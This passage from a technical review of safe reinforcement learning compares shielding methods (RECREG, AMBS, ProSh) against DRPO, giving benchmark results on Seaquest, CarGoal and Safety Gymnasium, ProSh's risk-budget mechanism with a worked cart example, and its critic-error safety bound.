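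RECREG performed worse when it had to learn the risks. On the small Pacman task, the version that learns a safety critic directly was safe in 89.4% of episodes, against a target of 99%. The version that estimates transition probabilities was safe in 98.4%, but its return was only 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the critic version. These results are closer to DRPO's situation than those in the table.

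For large problems, RECREG uses a world model, like the 2023 Atari shield, but it simulates the backup policy after the proposed action. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this version on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, keep enough oxygen and avoid being hit. The other gave it 30 steps to surface after picking up a diver. The results are averages over five runs:

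| Method | First rule: return, violation rate (×10⁻⁴) | Second rule: return, violation rate (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 2,440, 5.3 | 2,440, 17.9 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 706, 9.8 | 580, 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350, 4.2 | 2,480, 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140, 4.4 | 2,700, 2.5 |

RECREG had the highest return under both rules but not the fewest violations. Its lead over AMBS in return under the second rule was well within the variation between runs. Under the first rule, even the agent without a safety method had few violations, because playing well already means staying alive and rescuing divers.

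The Seaquest runs used a fixed limit of 1% per step, which is too loose for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. The limits add up to 270 over a full episode of 27,000 steps, and their sum would have to stay below 1. The shield could hardly have enforced a much stricter limit, because it sampled only 512 futures per check, so a single failure among them gives an estimated risk of 0.2%. Even with this few samples, RECREG and AMBS took about twice as long to train as the same agent without a shield.

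On a version of CarGoal with camera images, RECREG cut the violation rate from 8.4% to 0.4%, but the return fell from 17.4 to 7.6. AMBS had almost the same results, so simulating the backup policy instead of the main policy made little measurable difference there, although in theory it should allow more actions.

### Budgeting expected cost without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a method that carries a risk budget in the state but needs neither a model nor simulations. The budget is a number x, the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. A backup policy learns to minimise cost, and a backup critic learns the lowest expected cost that can follow each action.

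ProSh shields the main policy's distribution over actions rather than a single proposed action. The main policy assigns a budget to each action, and the shield raises any budget that is lower than the backup critic's estimate for that action. If the average budget exceeds x, the shield mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average down to x.

For example, leaving out discounting, suppose that the cart has a budget of 0.10 and these options:

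| Action | Expected cost | Probability before the shield | Probability after the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.15 | 80% | 60% |
| Coast | 0.05 | 20% | 15% |
| Brake (backup action) | 0.01 | 0% | 25% |

The shield reduces the average cost from 0.13 to 0.10. The push remains the most likely action even though its expected cost is above the budget, because the lower-cost actions offset it. If x falls below the lowest cost that the critic estimates is achievable, the system always executes the backup action.

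After each step, the new budget is the critic's estimate of the amount the next state needs, plus any surplus that the main policy assigned to the action. The budget is therefore larger after an unlucky outcome and smaller after a lucky one.

The safety theorem allows for a critic that is wrong. If its error is at most Δ for every state and action, the expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

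where x₀ is the starting budget and γ is the discount factor for costs. The second term adds up the critic's errors over the whole future. With γ = 0.99, it equals 200Δ, so an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which doubles a budget of 10. The bound holds throughout training, but it is loose at the start, when the critic knows little. It also depends on the largest error anywhere, which nobody can measure for a neural network on a continuous task. DRPO has no comparable result that converts critic error into a limit for the episode.

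ProSh also collects better data for its backup critic than DRPO does. In some training episodes, the main policy acts up to a certain step and the backup policy acts for the rest. These episodes show what the backup policy can achieve from states the main policy reaches. DRPO's critic has to estimate this from single steps.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. They set the cost limit at 5 for the two Goal tasks and 10 for the others, much stricter than the usual 25. ProSh stayed below the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on the two tasks where a robot drives in circles. On PointGoal and CarGoal, its average cost was mostly within the limit, but part of the spread between runs was above it. On these two tasks, the only safer method earned almost no reward, and two less safe methods earned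 more than ProSh.

ProSh controls the average cost, so it can't distinguish a policy that costs 5 in every episode from one that costs 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest. At β = 0.977, their cost quantiles are 5 and 100. The budget does not rule out a fatal action either. If the backup action is free and a push is certain to cause a crash with a cost of 1, a budget of 0.1 allows the cart to push with 10% probability. DRPO's switch would reject that push every time if its critic estimated the risk accurately.
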